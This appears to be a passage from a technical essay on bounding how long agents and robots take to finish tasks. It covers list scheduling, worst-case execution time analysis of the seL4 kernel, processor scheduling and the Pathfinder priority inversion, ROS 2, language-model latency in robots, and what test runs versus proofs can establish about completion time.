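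His bound follows from two quantities. Let W be the total length of all jobs, and let L be the length of the longest chain of jobs that have to run one after another. A machine stands idle only if no waiting job is ready, so every waiting job must then depend on a job that is still running. Tracing back from the job that finishes last gives a chain of dependent jobs, one of which is running whenever a machine is idle. Machines can therefore be idle for no more than L hours, and at most m − 1 of them at once. If the whole schedule takes T hours, the m machines have mT hours between them, which they spend either working or idle:

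mT ≤ W + (m − 1)L

Dividing by m gives T ≤ W/m + (1 − 1/m)L. No schedule can be shorter than W/m or L, so T is at most 2 − 1/m times the best possible length.

This bound is easy to turn into hours, unlike the factor for the cleaning robot, because the owner can calculate W and L from the list of jobs without knowing the best schedule.

Graham also found that a list schedule can take longer when the work becomes easier. In one of his examples, nine jobs take 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 hours, in the order of the list. Job 9 has to wait for job 1, and jobs 5 to 8 have to wait for job 4.

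| Situation | Time until all jobs are done |
|---|---|
| Three machines | 12 hours |
| Three machines, every job one hour shorter | 13 hours |
| Four machines, original job lengths | 15 hours |

With three machines and the original lengths, job 1 ends at hour 3, an hour before job 4. Only the long job 9 is ready then, so it starts immediately and ends at hour 12. When every job is an hour shorter, jobs 1 and 4 both end at hour 2. Jobs 5, 6 and 7 come before job 9 on the list and occupy all three machines, so job 9 runs from hour 5 to hour 13. Adding a fourth machine with the original lengths also delays job 9, because job 4 can start immediately and jobs 5 to 8 then keep job 9 waiting until hour 6.

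An owner who schedules using the longest possible time for every job would therefore get 12 hours, and would miss the deadline if the jobs went faster than expected. But with W = 34 and L = 12, the formula gives a limit of 19 hours and 20 minutes for three machines. This limit holds for every combination of shorter jobs, because shortening jobs cannot increase W or L.

Graham's bound covers the execution time of a schedule but not the decision time. A computer can follow a list in almost no time, whereas finding the best schedule is NP-hard. For the shortened jobs, the best schedule takes 10 hours, 3 fewer than the list schedule, because job 9 starts as soon as job 1 ends.

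The bound also limits how long it is worth searching for a better schedule. With three machines, the best schedule is at least 3/5 as long as the list schedule, so a better one can save at most 40% of the time. For a 13-hour list schedule, that is 5 hours and 12 minutes. If the machines stand idle during the search, searching for longer than that makes the work finish later than it would have with the list schedule.

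The same trade-off arises in planning for robot fleets. *Planning over MAPF Agent Dependencies via Multi-Dependency PIBT* (2026) analyses a planner in which robots may have to replan several times because their paths conflict. If it plans three steps ahead for 100 robots, with five options at each step, each robot has 5³ = 125 possible paths. Without a limit on replanning, the worst-case bound on the search is proportional to the number of ways to combine these paths, 125¹⁰⁰, or about 10²¹⁰. If each robot may replan at most ten times, the bound is proportional to 100 × 10 × 125 = 125,000. A robot that has used up its attempts must take a path already known to be safe, even if a longer search would have found a faster one.

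## From steps to seconds on real processors and robot software

To turn a limit on the number of actions into a limit in seconds, the owner has to know how long each action can take. For driving, a minimum speed is enough. For the software that chooses the actions, she needs a limit on how long its code runs and another on how long it waits for the processor, which it usually shares with other programs.

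### The longest running time of a piece of code

The worst-case execution time of a piece of code is an upper limit on how long it takes to run on a given processor, not counting interruptions. Timing many runs and taking the slowest gives only an estimate, because those runs may have missed a slower case. Engineers who need certainty calculate the limit from the program and a model of the processor.

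The calculation starts from the executable program, since the compiler may have rearranged the source code. A tool divides the program into blocks of instructions that always run from start to end, calculates the longest time each block can take, and looks for the slowest route through them.

It needs a bound on how many times each loop can run. For example, if the software checks every cell on the cleaning robot's map, the bound is the number of cells. Without these bounds, the slowest route through the code would have no end.

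The timing analysis also has to exclude routes that no run can take. Suppose one part of the program takes 300 processor cycles if the robot's load is zero and 100 if it isn't, and a later part takes 100 cycles if the load is zero and 500 if it isn't. Adding the slower branches gives 800 cycles, but if the load doesn't change between the two parts, no run takes both, and the true maximum is 600.

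The time for a single instruction varies too. A processor keeps copies of recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory. Reading from the cache may take one cycle, and reading from main memory a hundred. Unless the tool can show that the data will be in the cache, it has to assume the slow read. Processors also have pipelines, which start an instruction before earlier ones have finished, so an instruction's time can depend on the ones before it.

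### A kernel that always returns, and how soon

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that shares out a computer's processor and memory. Its developers proved that it meets its specification, and therefore that every request to the kernel eventually returns. As with Winikoff's robot, that proof set no time limit. When Blackham, Shi and colleagues, in *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (2011), analysed how long the kernel can take, they found operations that had no fixed limit and during which the kernel could not respond to devices.

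One cause was a shortcut that normally saved time. When a program had to wait for a message, the kernel left it in the queue of programs ready to run, because the message usually came soon. In the worst case, the kernel had to clear many waiting programs from the queue before it found one that could run. The researchers removed this shortcut and broke up other long operations, so the limit no longer depended on how many objects the system contained.

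They then analysed all 8,700 lines of C code, entering the bounds of 56 loops by hand. The first result was over 20 milliseconds, for a route that no run could take. After they had excluded several such routes, the limits were much lower:

| Requests the system allows | Calculated limit | Slowest measured run |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,634.8 µs | 305.2 µs |
| Only messages and scheduling | 387.4 µs | 46.4 µs |

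A signal from a device may arrive just after the kernel has started its longest request, and passing the signal on takes up to another 104.7 microseconds. The guaranteed response time is therefore 1.74 milliseconds, or 492.1 microseconds if the designer ensures that no program makes the longer requests at critical times.

The calculated limits are five to eight times the measured times, even though the researchers built their tests to follow the slowest routes. The true worst case lies between the two. Part of the gap comes from the cache, which discards entries at random, so the analysis could rely on only 8 of its 32 kilobytes. The researchers also switched off a second cache and branch prediction, which their model did not cover, so the limits don't apply to a processor with these features on.

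Shorter limits can require new proofs. Blackham, Shi and Heiser (2012), in *Improving Interrupt Response Time in a Verifiable Protected Microkernel*, report cutting the limit for a request from 3,851 to 332 microseconds, mostly by dividing long operations into small steps and checking for device signals between them. The figures from 2011 already included some of these changes. They estimate the work of re-verifying one change, to how the kernel creates objects, at about nine person-months. Sewell, Kam and Heiser (2017), in *High-assurance timing analysis for a high-assurance real-time OS*, found all the loop bounds automatically.

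### Processors without published timings

The analysis depends on knowing the longest time each instruction can take, which the processor's maker may not publish. Arm, whose designs are in most phones, stopped publishing these times when it introduced processors that run instructions out of order, according to *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026). It also stopped publishing them for its simpler processors, but later resumed for those. As a result, the seL4 kernel lost its timing guarantees, and it has since changed so much that the old figures no longer apply.

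Sillitoe and colleagues are repeating the analysis for RISC-V, an open processor standard with published designs. Their tool can now process the whole kernel in about three hours. It gives a limit of 21 million cycles, or 21 milliseconds at a billion cycles per second. This is only a rough indication because the analysis uses invented instruction times and assumes that every loop runs ten times.

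To get real instruction times, they simulate each part of the processor with random inputs and record the longest delay. They then use a model checker to try to prove that no input takes longer. If one does, the model checker finds it, and they raise the limit or correct their assumptions. They expect to finish in early 2027. Some loops will still have no fixed bound, because their length depends on how the owner configures the system.

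### Waiting for the processor

Suppose the cleaning robot's processor has three regular tasks, and each must finish before it is next due.

| Task | Longest running time | Due every |
|---|---|---|
| Check the bumper | 2 ms | 10 ms |
| Control the wheels | 6 ms | 20 ms |
| Apply the seven rules | 15 ms | 50 ms |

The tasks in the upper rows are more urgent and may interrupt those below. The longest wait occurs when all three become due at once. If C is the running time of a task and R is its response time, the time from when it is due until it finishes, then

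R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

The sum covers every more urgent task j, which takes Cⱼ and is due every Tⱼ. Since R appears on both sides, the calculation starts with R = C and repeats until the result stops changing. For the rules, it gives 15, 25, 33, 35 and 35 again, so they finish within 35 milliseconds, well before the limit of 50. The wheels need at most 8 milliseconds and the bumper 2.

A small increase in running time can cause a much larger increase in response time. If the rules took 20 milliseconds to run, their response time would be 40 milliseconds. If they took 21, it would be 49, because they would still be running when the bumper and the wheels are next due. A loose execution-time limit can therefore make a system fail this test even though it would meet every deadline in practice.

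These figures complete the bound for the 2×2 floor. The measure M gave at most 29 moves, 29 other actions and 58 units of distance for a robot that carries one unit. After an action ends, up to 50 milliseconds may pass before the rules run again, and running them may take another 35. The robot makes at most 59 decisions, one for each action and one to stop, which together take up to about 5 seconds. If it needs at most 3 seconds per unit of distance and 4 seconds for every other action, it finishes within 174 + 116 + 5 = 295 seconds, or just under five minutes.

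### Priority inversion on Mars

The formula assumes that a task never has to wait for a less urgent one. This assumption failed on NASA's Pathfinder spacecraft in 1997, when its computer kept resetting on Mars. Reeves (1997), who led the spacecraft's software team, explains the resets in *What really happened on Mars?*

Every 0.125 seconds, the spacecraft exchanged data with its instruments. An urgent task distributed the results and had to finish before another task prepared the next exchange. To pass on weather data, the urgent task needed a lock, which allows only one task at a time to use a shared piece of data. Medium-priority tasks that didn't need the lock sometimes interrupted the low-priority weather task while it held the lock. While they ran, the weather task couldn't release the lock, so the urgent task couldn't continue. The computer detected the missed deadline and reset itself,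 which postponed the rest of that day's activities until the next.

The weather task could have continued as soon as the medium-priority tasks paused, so this priority inversion isn't a deadlock. The team solved the problem by switching on priority inheritance, which the operating system's maker had left off by default to improve performance. With it on, a task that holds a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock, just as robots inherit priority in PIBT. Jones and Reeves (1997) credit the method to a 1990 paper by Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky.

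The cleaning robot could have the same problem. Suppose the rules task holds a lock for 3 milliseconds, and the bumper check needs it. If the wheels task interrupts the rules task for 6 milliseconds, the bumper check finishes after 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 milliseconds and misses its 10-millisecond deadline. With priority inheritance, the wheels task has to wait, and the bumper check finishes after 3 + 2 = 5 milliseconds. The wait for the lock then depends only on how long the rules task holds it.

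Reeves's team had seen a reset before landing but couldn't reproduce it. Their prelaunch tests had included less data than the spacecraft later collected on Mars. When they ran the same activities in the laboratory, the fault appeared within 18 hours.

Sometimes nothing reports that a shared resource is free, and the computer has to rely on a clock. Attiya and Lynch (1989), in *Time Bounds for Real-Time Process Control in the Presence of Timing Uncertainty*, consider control rods in a nuclear reactor, of which only one may move at a time. For n rods and a single computer, they prove that the longest wait for permission, under the best possible method, is exactly

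n × c₂ × (⌊(m + l)/c₁⌋ + 1) + l

where m is the longest time a rod moves, l is the longest time between two steps of the program, and clock ticks are between c₁ and c₂ apart. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With five rods that move for up to 10 seconds, ticks of 0.9 to 1.1 seconds and steps of 0.1 seconds, the wait can reach 66.1 seconds. It would be 50 if the computer knew immediately when a rod had stopped.

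### Agent platforms

Software for building agents often schedules work without regard to deadlines. Calvaresi, Albanese and colleagues found in *Timing Reliability for Local Schedulers in Multi-Agent Systems* that Jason, a platform for programs in a version of AgentSpeak, in effect handles an agent's intentions in order of arrival. JADE, another widely used platform, handles an agent's behaviours the same way.

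The simulated agents had regular tasks of their own and took on more from other agents. In the worst group, ten heavily loaded agents with tasks of mixed sizes missed 26% of their deadlines when they worked in order of arrival, and 28% with round robin, which gives each task a short turn. Every set of tasks was light enough that "earliest deadline first", which always runs the task with the nearest deadline, could meet all the deadlines.

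One of the simulated agents had a 6-second task that arrived every 11 seconds, and it accepted another 6-second task that arrived every 30. Together they need only 75% of the processor's time. But if the agent runs tasks in order of arrival and the second task starts just before the first arrives, the first finishes almost 12 seconds after arriving and misses its 11-second deadline. If the first task can interrupt the second, they finish within 6 and 18 seconds of arriving, respectively, so both always meet their deadlines.

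Many of the simulated groups missed no deadlines even without a suitable scheduler, but other tasks, or the same tasks with different starting times, could still miss theirs. With earliest deadline first, an agent can check whether all deadlines are safe before it accepts a task. It divides each task's running time by its period and adds up the results, and the total must be at most 1. The check is reliable only if no task runs longer than assumed. Calvaresi and colleagues therefore recommend a scheduler that also reserves a share of the processor for accepted tasks, so that one that runs too long can't delay the others.

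### Checking deadlines and behaviour together

Response times in robot software are hard to calculate by hand because tasks often share data and run on several processor cores. *Formal Verification of Complex Robotic Systems on Resource-Constrained Platforms* (Foughali, Berthomieu and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a model checker on the flight software of a four-rotor drone, with a model that includes the number of cores and the rule for choosing the next task.

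When the ten tasks ran in order of arrival, they needed three cores to meet every deadline. A task due every millisecond could have to wait behind one due every four milliseconds. When tasks with shorter periods went first, two cores were enough.

Foughali and colleagues used the same model to prove that the software always becomes ready for new requests after handling one, and that with four cores it processes certain incoming data within 0.27 to 0.32 milliseconds. A laptop took about six minutes to build the model's more than seven million states. The results cover every run of the model, but they hold for the real drone only if the model's execution times are correct.

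### ROS 2

Many robots use ROS 2, a framework that connects a robot's programs with each other. These programs contain functions, known as callbacks, that run when a message arrives or a timer expires. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard scheduler in versions from 2020 to 2024. The scheduler collected the callbacks that were ready, at most one instance of each, and ran them all to the end before looking for new ones.

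The cleaning robot's bumper check might become due just after the scheduler has collected the other two tasks. It then waits 6 + 15 = 21 milliseconds and finishes after 23, although its limit is 10. By that time three bumper checks are due, but the scheduler runs only one.

Casini and colleagues report that giving timers their own thread can help but isn't always feasible in complex systems. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) describes a different solution for robots with a single processor. The solution modifies a scheduler that ROS 2 added in 2023 so that engineers can analyse programs with the standard methods for fixed-priority or earliest-deadline-first scheduling.

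A bound for ROS 2 also requires a bound for the operating system underneath, usually Linux. Engineers mostly rely on long series of measurements for Linux instead of a calculated limit.

### Language models inside robots

A language model produces its answer in a loop, one token (a short piece of text) at a time, so a cap on the number of tokens limits the loop. If a robot's own computer needs at most 20 milliseconds per token, an answer of up to 500 tokens takes at most 10 seconds, plus the time to read the input. If the model runs on a remote server, the network and other customers' requests may also delay the answer, usually with no guaranteed limit.

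*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured how long models took to handle a command to a humanoid robot. Three small cloud models had medians of 4.4 to 5.9 seconds and 95th percentiles of 8.5 to 13 seconds. A local model had a median of 1.26 seconds. In one session where the provider did not cache the earlier conversation, the typical delay grew from 17.6 to 85 seconds as the conversation got longer.

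If a model needed 5 seconds for each of the cleaning robot's 59 decisions, it would spend almost five minutes deciding, about as long as the limit for all the driving and handling. Assuming a fixed time per decision is optimistic, because a median doesn't bound the slowest answer. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) ran each model 300 times and used that model's slowest time as the deadline. The next call could still be slower, so the program includes a routine for late answers.

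Direct control of a robot's movements allows far less time. According to *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026), tasks that involve contact with objects typically require a new result at least every 33 milliseconds. Some systems compute the next movements while the robot carries out the current ones. This hides the delay, but the robot then acts on older observations.

A slow model can also delay other software on the same chip. *Selective ROM Weight Storage for Responsive LLM Control on Edge Robots* (2026) simulated a control task that couldn't interrupt a language model, and the task missed 74% of its deadlines. *EdgePace* (2026) tested a scheduler that protects sensor processing, with a limit of 40 milliseconds from sensing to command. The scheduler reduced missed deadlines but did not eliminate them.

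*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* concludes that a language model should make only decisions that can wait as long as a turn in a conversation. Emergency stops and similar reactions belong in simple programs on the robot itself, for which engineers can calculate a time limit.

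## What test runs can and cannot establish about completion time

Calculating a time limit requires a model of the agent, its processor and its surroundings. An owner can do without a model by running the agent many times and recording how long each run takes. The recorded times reflect any delays that occurred, from slow memory to a wet floor. An agent's slowest runs are often rare, though, so tests can miss the delays that cause them. Winikoff tried every case for his robot on a very small floor, which shows exactly how rare its slowest runs are.

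### Trying every case

Winikoff wanted to know how far the robot travels when it finishes, so he excluded the situations that stop it from finishing. There was always a bin, and the robot always started with a blank map. He varied everything else on the 2×2 grid: zero to three units of rubbish in each cell, a capacity of one to four units, every load the robot could start with, every starting cell, and one to four bins. This gives

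4⁴ × 14 × 4 × 4 = 57,344

configurations, where 14 is the number of combinations of capacity and starting load. He ran four versions of the robot from each of them.

| Robot | Average distance | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6.18 | 3 | 26 |
| Collects until it is full | 6.23 | 3 | 26 |
| Chooses the nearest suitable cell | 5.35 | 3 | 26 |
| Both improvements | 5.25 | 3 | 26 |

Together, the two improvements reduced the average distance by 15% but did not change the longest distance. On the 3×2 grid, where he ran 917,504 configurations, choosing the nearest cell reduced the average from 14.6 to 11.75, but the longest distance stayed at 56. An owner who compared only averages would not see that the improved robot still takes just as long on the worst floor.

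Most runs were much shorter than the longest. About 99% of the basic robot's runs covered 17 units or less on the smaller grid and 36 or less on the larger one. The longest distance occurred in only 4 configurations on each grid. On the 2×2 grid, these four differ only in the amount of rubbish in the bin's cell, which doesn't affect the distance.

### Looking for the worst case at random

Suppose the owner picks configurations at random instead, each with the same probability. One in 14,336 is a worst case on the 2×2 grid, so the probability that 1,000 tests all miss it is

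(1 − 1/14,336)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.93

She would need about 43,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the 26-unit run at least once, and about 687,000 for the 56-unit run on the 3×2 grid. Each figure is about three quarters of the number of configurations in its case, so with about a third more tests she could try them all and be certain.

Even if a random test produces the 26-unit run, she can't tell that it is the longest, because her results don't rule out a run of 27 units.

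### What 59 runs establish

A sample of runs is much better evidence for a quantile bound, a limit that a stated share of runs, such as 95%, stays under. Let Q be the true 95% quantile. Each run has at most a 95% chance of finishing in less than Q, so the chance that 59 independent runs all finish in less than Q is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The owner can therefore be 95% confident that the slowest of the 59 took at least as long as Q. If it did, at least 95% of future runs will take no longer than that run.

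A stricter quantile needs more runs:

| Share of runs that the slowest test should cover | Runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The calculation holds for any distribution of completion times and any number of possible instances, so 59 runs are enough for a warehouse as well as for a floor with four cells.

But the runs have to be independent, and the robot must meet the same mix of situations in use as in the tests. If the owner does all her tests on one quiet afternoon, they may share a fast network connection that is slow the next morning. The mix changes if she tests on Winikoff's full set of configurations but then buys a robot that can carry only one unit and uses it on floors with one bin. The 26-unit run occurs in one of 512 such configurations, 28 times as often as in her tests. If the robot cleans once a day, she can expect that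 run about every 17 months instead of every 39 years.

The rule also does not bound the maximum completion time. If one run in a thousand takes a whole day, there is a 94% chance that 59 tests will include no such run. The quantile bound would still be correct, because it allows 5% of runs to take any amount of time. For search programs with heavy-tailed running times, meaning extremely long runs are not especially rare, that 5% can account for most of the total time.

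### Estimating times beyond the slowest test

Some engineers need a time limit that fewer than one run in a million will exceed. With the method above, establishing this would take about three million tests. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, can estimate such a limit from fewer tests. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

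To apply extreme value theory to running times, an engineer divides the test runs into groups, takes the slowest run from each group, and fits a curve to these values. If the distribution of these maxima approaches a stable shape as the groups get larger, that shape belongs to a known family of curves. The engineer can then use the fitted curve to calculate a time that the slowest run in a group has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding. Edgar and Burns proposed this for computer programs in 2001.

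A very crude version of such an estimate, using Winikoff's figures, shows how it can go wrong. On the 2×2 grid, about 7% of runs exceed 10 units and about 1% exceed 17, so the share falls by a factor of seven over seven units. If it kept falling at this rate, one run in a million would exceed about 50 units, but no run can exceed 26.

That error is on the safe side, but the opposite one is also possible. Suppose a robot normally takes five to ten minutes, but once in 10,000 runs it has to wait an hour for its software to restart. A series of 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance of containing no restart. A curve fitted to such a series describes only the normal runs, and may put the time exceeded in one run in a million far below an hour.

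Griffin and Burns examined the method's assumptions in 2010. The method treats times as continuous and runs as independent draws from a single distribution, but a program's running time often jumps when it takes a different route through the code. They proposed additional restrictions to keep the estimates safe. Some supporters of the method instead change the hardware, for example by making the cache discard entries at random, so that running times behave more like random draws. This can help with variation from the processor, but not with floors that were left out of the test runs.

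### Searching for slow cases

Testers can also look for slow cases deliberately. A search program starts with any input, makes small changes, and keeps each one that makes the agent take longer. Researchers have tested real-time software this way since the 1990s, and SlowFuzz, a tool Petsios and colleagues presented in 2017, does the same for ordinary programs.

Such a search can find in a few steps what random tests would almost certainly miss, but it can also get stuck. Suppose it reaches a 2×2 floor with one bin and one unit of rubbish in each cell, where a robot with a capacity of four starts with a load in the far corner and travels 10 units. Adding rubbish to a cell doesn't lengthen the journey, because the robot can carry three units as easily as one. Neither does reducing the robot's capacity, because there is only one unit to carry. No single change makes the journey longer, so a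 search that keeps only improvements stops at 10.

If it also keeps changes that make no difference, it can reduce the capacity to one and then raise the three cells to three units each. The distance rises from 10 to 14, 18 and finally 26.

The worst case is at least as long as the slowest run a search finds, and no longer than the upper limit a proof gives. For the basic robot on this floor, the improved progress measure gave an upper limit of 58, so if a search had stopped at 10, the owner would know only that the worst case was between 10 and 58. She couldn't tell from that range whether the search had missed slower runs or the proof's limit was too high.

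### More behaviours than anyone can test

An agent that can recover from failures may behave in many ways from the same start, which adds to the difficulty of testing many starting situations. In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) counted the paths through programs for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. These agents choose a plan from a library to suit their current beliefs and try another if it fails. Winikoff's robot is written in a language for such agents.

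In one example, an agent can get home by train, bicycle or bus. The train and bus plans have four steps each, and the bicycle plan has one. If nothing goes wrong, there are three possible paths, one for each plan. Now suppose that any step can fail, that after a failure the agent tries a plan it has not yet used, and that all three plans remain suitable. There are then 165 possible paths, of which 69 get the agent home and 96 end with every plan having failed. The shortest successful path has one step. The longest has nine, as when the train and bus plans both fail at their last step and the agent then takes the bicycle.

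If the agent has three such errands in a row and gives up as soon as one fails, the total rises to 792,285 paths. Winikoff and Cranefield found that handling failures increased the number of paths far more than they had expected, and that these agents have many more paths than conventional programs of similar size. An earlier analysis that Winikoff cites found more than 10¹¹ possible behaviours for an example from an industrial workflow system. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take over three years.

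Counting paths is useful because testers often aim to run each path at least once, and because an agent's earlier actions can affect how a later plan turns out. But testing every path would not establish the longest completion time, because a path records which steps the agent took but not amounts, such as how long each step lasted. The same step may take a second on one floor and a minute on another.

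The number of paths matters less to an owner who needs only a quantile bound. The 59-run rule works as well with 10¹¹ paths as with three, as long as each path is as likely in the tests as in use.

### Adding up the times of subtasks

Testing each part of a long task separately would save a lot of work, but Winikoff objects that test results don't combine the way proofs can. If an agent has to achieve one goal and then another, the tests of the second goal may start from situations that achieving the first never leads to. Two proofs can be combined if the result of the first guarantees the assumptions of the second.

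Proved time limits for consecutive stages of a task can be added together if each limit holds however the previous stage ended. For example, if a robot always reaches a room within 5 minutes, and always cleans it within 10 minutes whichever door it came in by, it finishes within 15 minutes.

The 95% quantile of a task's completion time is not generally the sum of its subtasks' 95% quantiles. Suppose two subtasks each take 1 minute in 96% of runs and 60 minutes in the other 4%. Each has a 95% quantile of 1 minute, so the sum is 2 minutes. If slow runs of the two subtasks are independent, at least one is slow in 7.8% of runs, and the 95% quantile of the total is 61 minutes. If the slow runs always coincide, the total exceeds 2 minutes in only 4% of runs, and its 95% quantile is 2 minutes. Testing the subtasks separately cannot show which case holds, however many runs are made.

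Adding quantiles sometimes gives too high a figure. If each of ten independent subtasks takes either 1 or 2 minutes with equal probability, their 95% quantiles add up to 20 minutes, but the 95% quantile of the total is 18. It is safe to divide the permitted failures among the subtasks. If two subtasks each stay within their limits in 97.5% of runs, the total stays within the sum of those limits in at least 95%. In the example with the slow runs, that sum is 120 minutes.

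When subtasks run in parallel, even their worst-case times can mislead, because finishing one subtask sooner can delay the whole, as Graham's schedules showed. A similar effect occurs when a language model operates a desktop computer. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from two or three seconds to at most 28 milliseconds. They report that this can make the whole task slower, because the screenshot may be taken before the screen has reacted, and the agent then spends time waiting and looking again. Asking a model to reason less can also make a task take longer. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 268 seconds per task at medium reasoning effort but 492 at low effort, because it made more mistakes and needed an average of 56 steps instead of 32.5.

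In a language-model agent, one subtask can also raise the cost of the next directly. The agent usually sends the model the whole conversation so far with every call. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, express the additional cost as

n_B × g_A

where g_A is the number of tokens that subtask A adds to the conversation and n_B is the number of calls in subtask B. If A leaves 10,000 tokens behind and B makes 20 calls, B consumes 200,000 more tokens than it would have after an A that left nothing. To add up limits for the two subtasks, the owner therefore also needs a limit on how much text A leaves behind.

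### Repeating a task with a language-model agent

Researchers have begun to measure how much a language-model agent's costs vary when it repeats the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this as a separate aspect of reliability called resource consistency, because an agent is hard to budget for when its costs and delays vary.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models attempt 500 programming tasks, four times each. On average, the run that used the most tokens on a task used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and in extreme cases up to 30 times as many. Runs that used many tokens tended to view and edit the same files repeatedly, and were not reliably more successful.

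Four runs reveal little about the upper end of the range. If runs are independent and no two are equal, a fifth run has a one-in-five chance of using more tokens than any of the previous four. As runs are added, the ratio between the highest and lowest token counts can only grow or stay the same. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), this ratio was typically about 2.5 for input tokens across ten runs of the same task. Those agents were not necessarily less consistent than the ones Bai and colleagues tested, since more runs tend to produce a larger ratio even with the same agent.

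Averages over many tasks vary much less than results for single tasks. In *ParetoSaddler* (2026), the standard deviation of cost was 25.6% of the mean for repeated runs of 20 tasks. If 20 independent tasks cost about the same, the standard deviation of their total would be 25.6%/√20, or 5.7% of the mean. This helps explain why *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) found that the cost of whole benchmark runs varied by 2.4% to 8.4%. The smaller figures are useful for comparing two agents, but not for someone waiting for a single task.

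The same applies to the few available measurements of running time. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort on 50 desktop tasks five times and report an average of 89.5 ± 2.2 seconds per task. One task that took 110 seconds longer than usual would shift that average by only 2.2 seconds. Times also vary within a single task. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that the same kind of model call took up to 30 times as long at one point in a programming task as at another, depending on how much text the model had to read and write.

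Token use is difficult to predict from other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained a program to give a range that should contain the total token use in 90% of runs. Ranges predicted before a run started contained the true figure in only 82%, and ranges based on the agent's own estimates did so in 53%. Human experts' estimates of how long a programmer would need are not a good guide either. Bai and colleagues found that these correlated only weakly with token use, and about 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also measures task length in human working time, not the agent's running time.

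Test results can also become unreliable when conditions change. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They measured program quality, not time. Fifty-two runs are nearly enough for the rule above, and would support a bound on the 95% quantile with 93% confidence. But on flights from a later year, the delivered programs kept only a third of their improvement, which more repetitions on the original data would not have revealed.

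### Errors that tests found and a proof missed

Tests are much better at finding mistakes than at finding the slowest run. Winikoff quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who warned about some code, "I have only proved it correct, not tried it". When Winikoff tested his own robot, it failed in ways his proof seemed to rule out, because the proof relied on assumptions he had not written down.

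The missing assumptions were a bin and a correct map. Without a bin, the robot has nowhere to take its rubbish. A wrong map can cause more than the endless loop of empty picks. If the map shows a dirty cell as clean, the robot never goes there. If it shows one unit where there are three, the outcome depends on the robot's capacity:

- **Capacity of one.** The robot removes one unit, the map shows zero, and the other two units stay on the floor.
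- **Capacity of two.** The robot removes two units and the map shows −1. Winikoff's program happened to use −1 as its mark for "unexplored", so the robot senses the cell again and recovers by accident.
- **Capacity of three or four.** The robot removes all three units and the map shows −2. No rule deals with this value, so the robot eventually stops with an error.

With a capacity of one, the robot would look fast in a timing test because it stops before the floor is clean. The owner therefore has to check whether the floor is clean as well as how long the robot ran.

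Winikoff found the endless loop and the runs that ended with rubbish still on the floor in 100 random tests. A thousand tests, which took less than half a second, also revealed the problems with −1 and −2. He gave each cell a 50% chance of containing rubbish and each map entry a 10% chance of a random value. If all amounts and capacities were equally likely, roughly one test in 120 would lead to a map entry of −2. A hundred tests would have a 43% chance of missing this, and a thousand would almost never miss it. The 26-unit run is more than a hundred times rarer in the class he used to measure distance.

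### Linking tests to proofs

Winikoff proposes combining tests, exhaustive small cases and proof, and changing only one thing at each step so that the cause of any difference is clear:

1. Test the program on selected cases, then run it on every case in a small class. If the second method finds more kinds of error, there were too few tests.
2. Run every case in a small class with both the program and an abstract model of it. Any difference shows that the two don't match.
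3. Compare the model's results with the proof. If the model fails in a case that the proof covers, the proof is wrong or lacks an assumption.

The exhaustive test of the robot on the 2×2 grid found only one kind of error that the 1,000 random tests had missed. It occurred on floors without a bin, which the random tests did not include. The abstract model failed in the same situations as the program, but the program did not match it exactly, because the model rejected negative amounts immediately. After Winikoff added the two missing assumptions, the model no longer failed. He concludes that the steps provide "some confidence" in the robot but does not say how much.

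He measured the robot's travel distance only with the program and did not apply all three steps to it. Comparing his result with the exact distance formula suggests that his maximum for the 3×2 grid is one unit too low because he left out some starting cells. More tests from the same list would never have found the missing unit, so the discrepancy is a good argument for his method.

In *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025) wrote a Timed Rebeca model of several robots that share a floor, and a matching simulation in ROS 2. When the simulation revealed a problem such as an inefficient path, they corrected both. The model checker found rare safety problems that ordinary simulation doesn't always reveal, and repeated simulations under similar conditions confirmed its predictions.

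Trinh and colleagues warn that such results depend on an accurate model, and that people often neglect to check this. Their own model represents a robot's laser scanner by rays 2° apart. At 5 metres, the gap between two rays is about 17 centimetres, so a chair leg could fit between them. Their comparison also used only software, so it can't show how well the model matches physical robots.

### Whether proofs about models apply to the world

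Researchers disagree about how far proofs can guarantee anything about the physical world. Tegmark and Omohundro argued in 2023 that provably safe systems are the only way to control very capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 to verify AI systems against a mathematical model of the world. Sceptics object that a proof applies only to the model, and that nobody can model a human body or a busy street precisely enough. They point out that when engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, it covered errors in the software and not the landing itself. Supporters reply that many of the guarantees they have in mind are much narrower, such as a guarantee that a chip will stop working after a set time.

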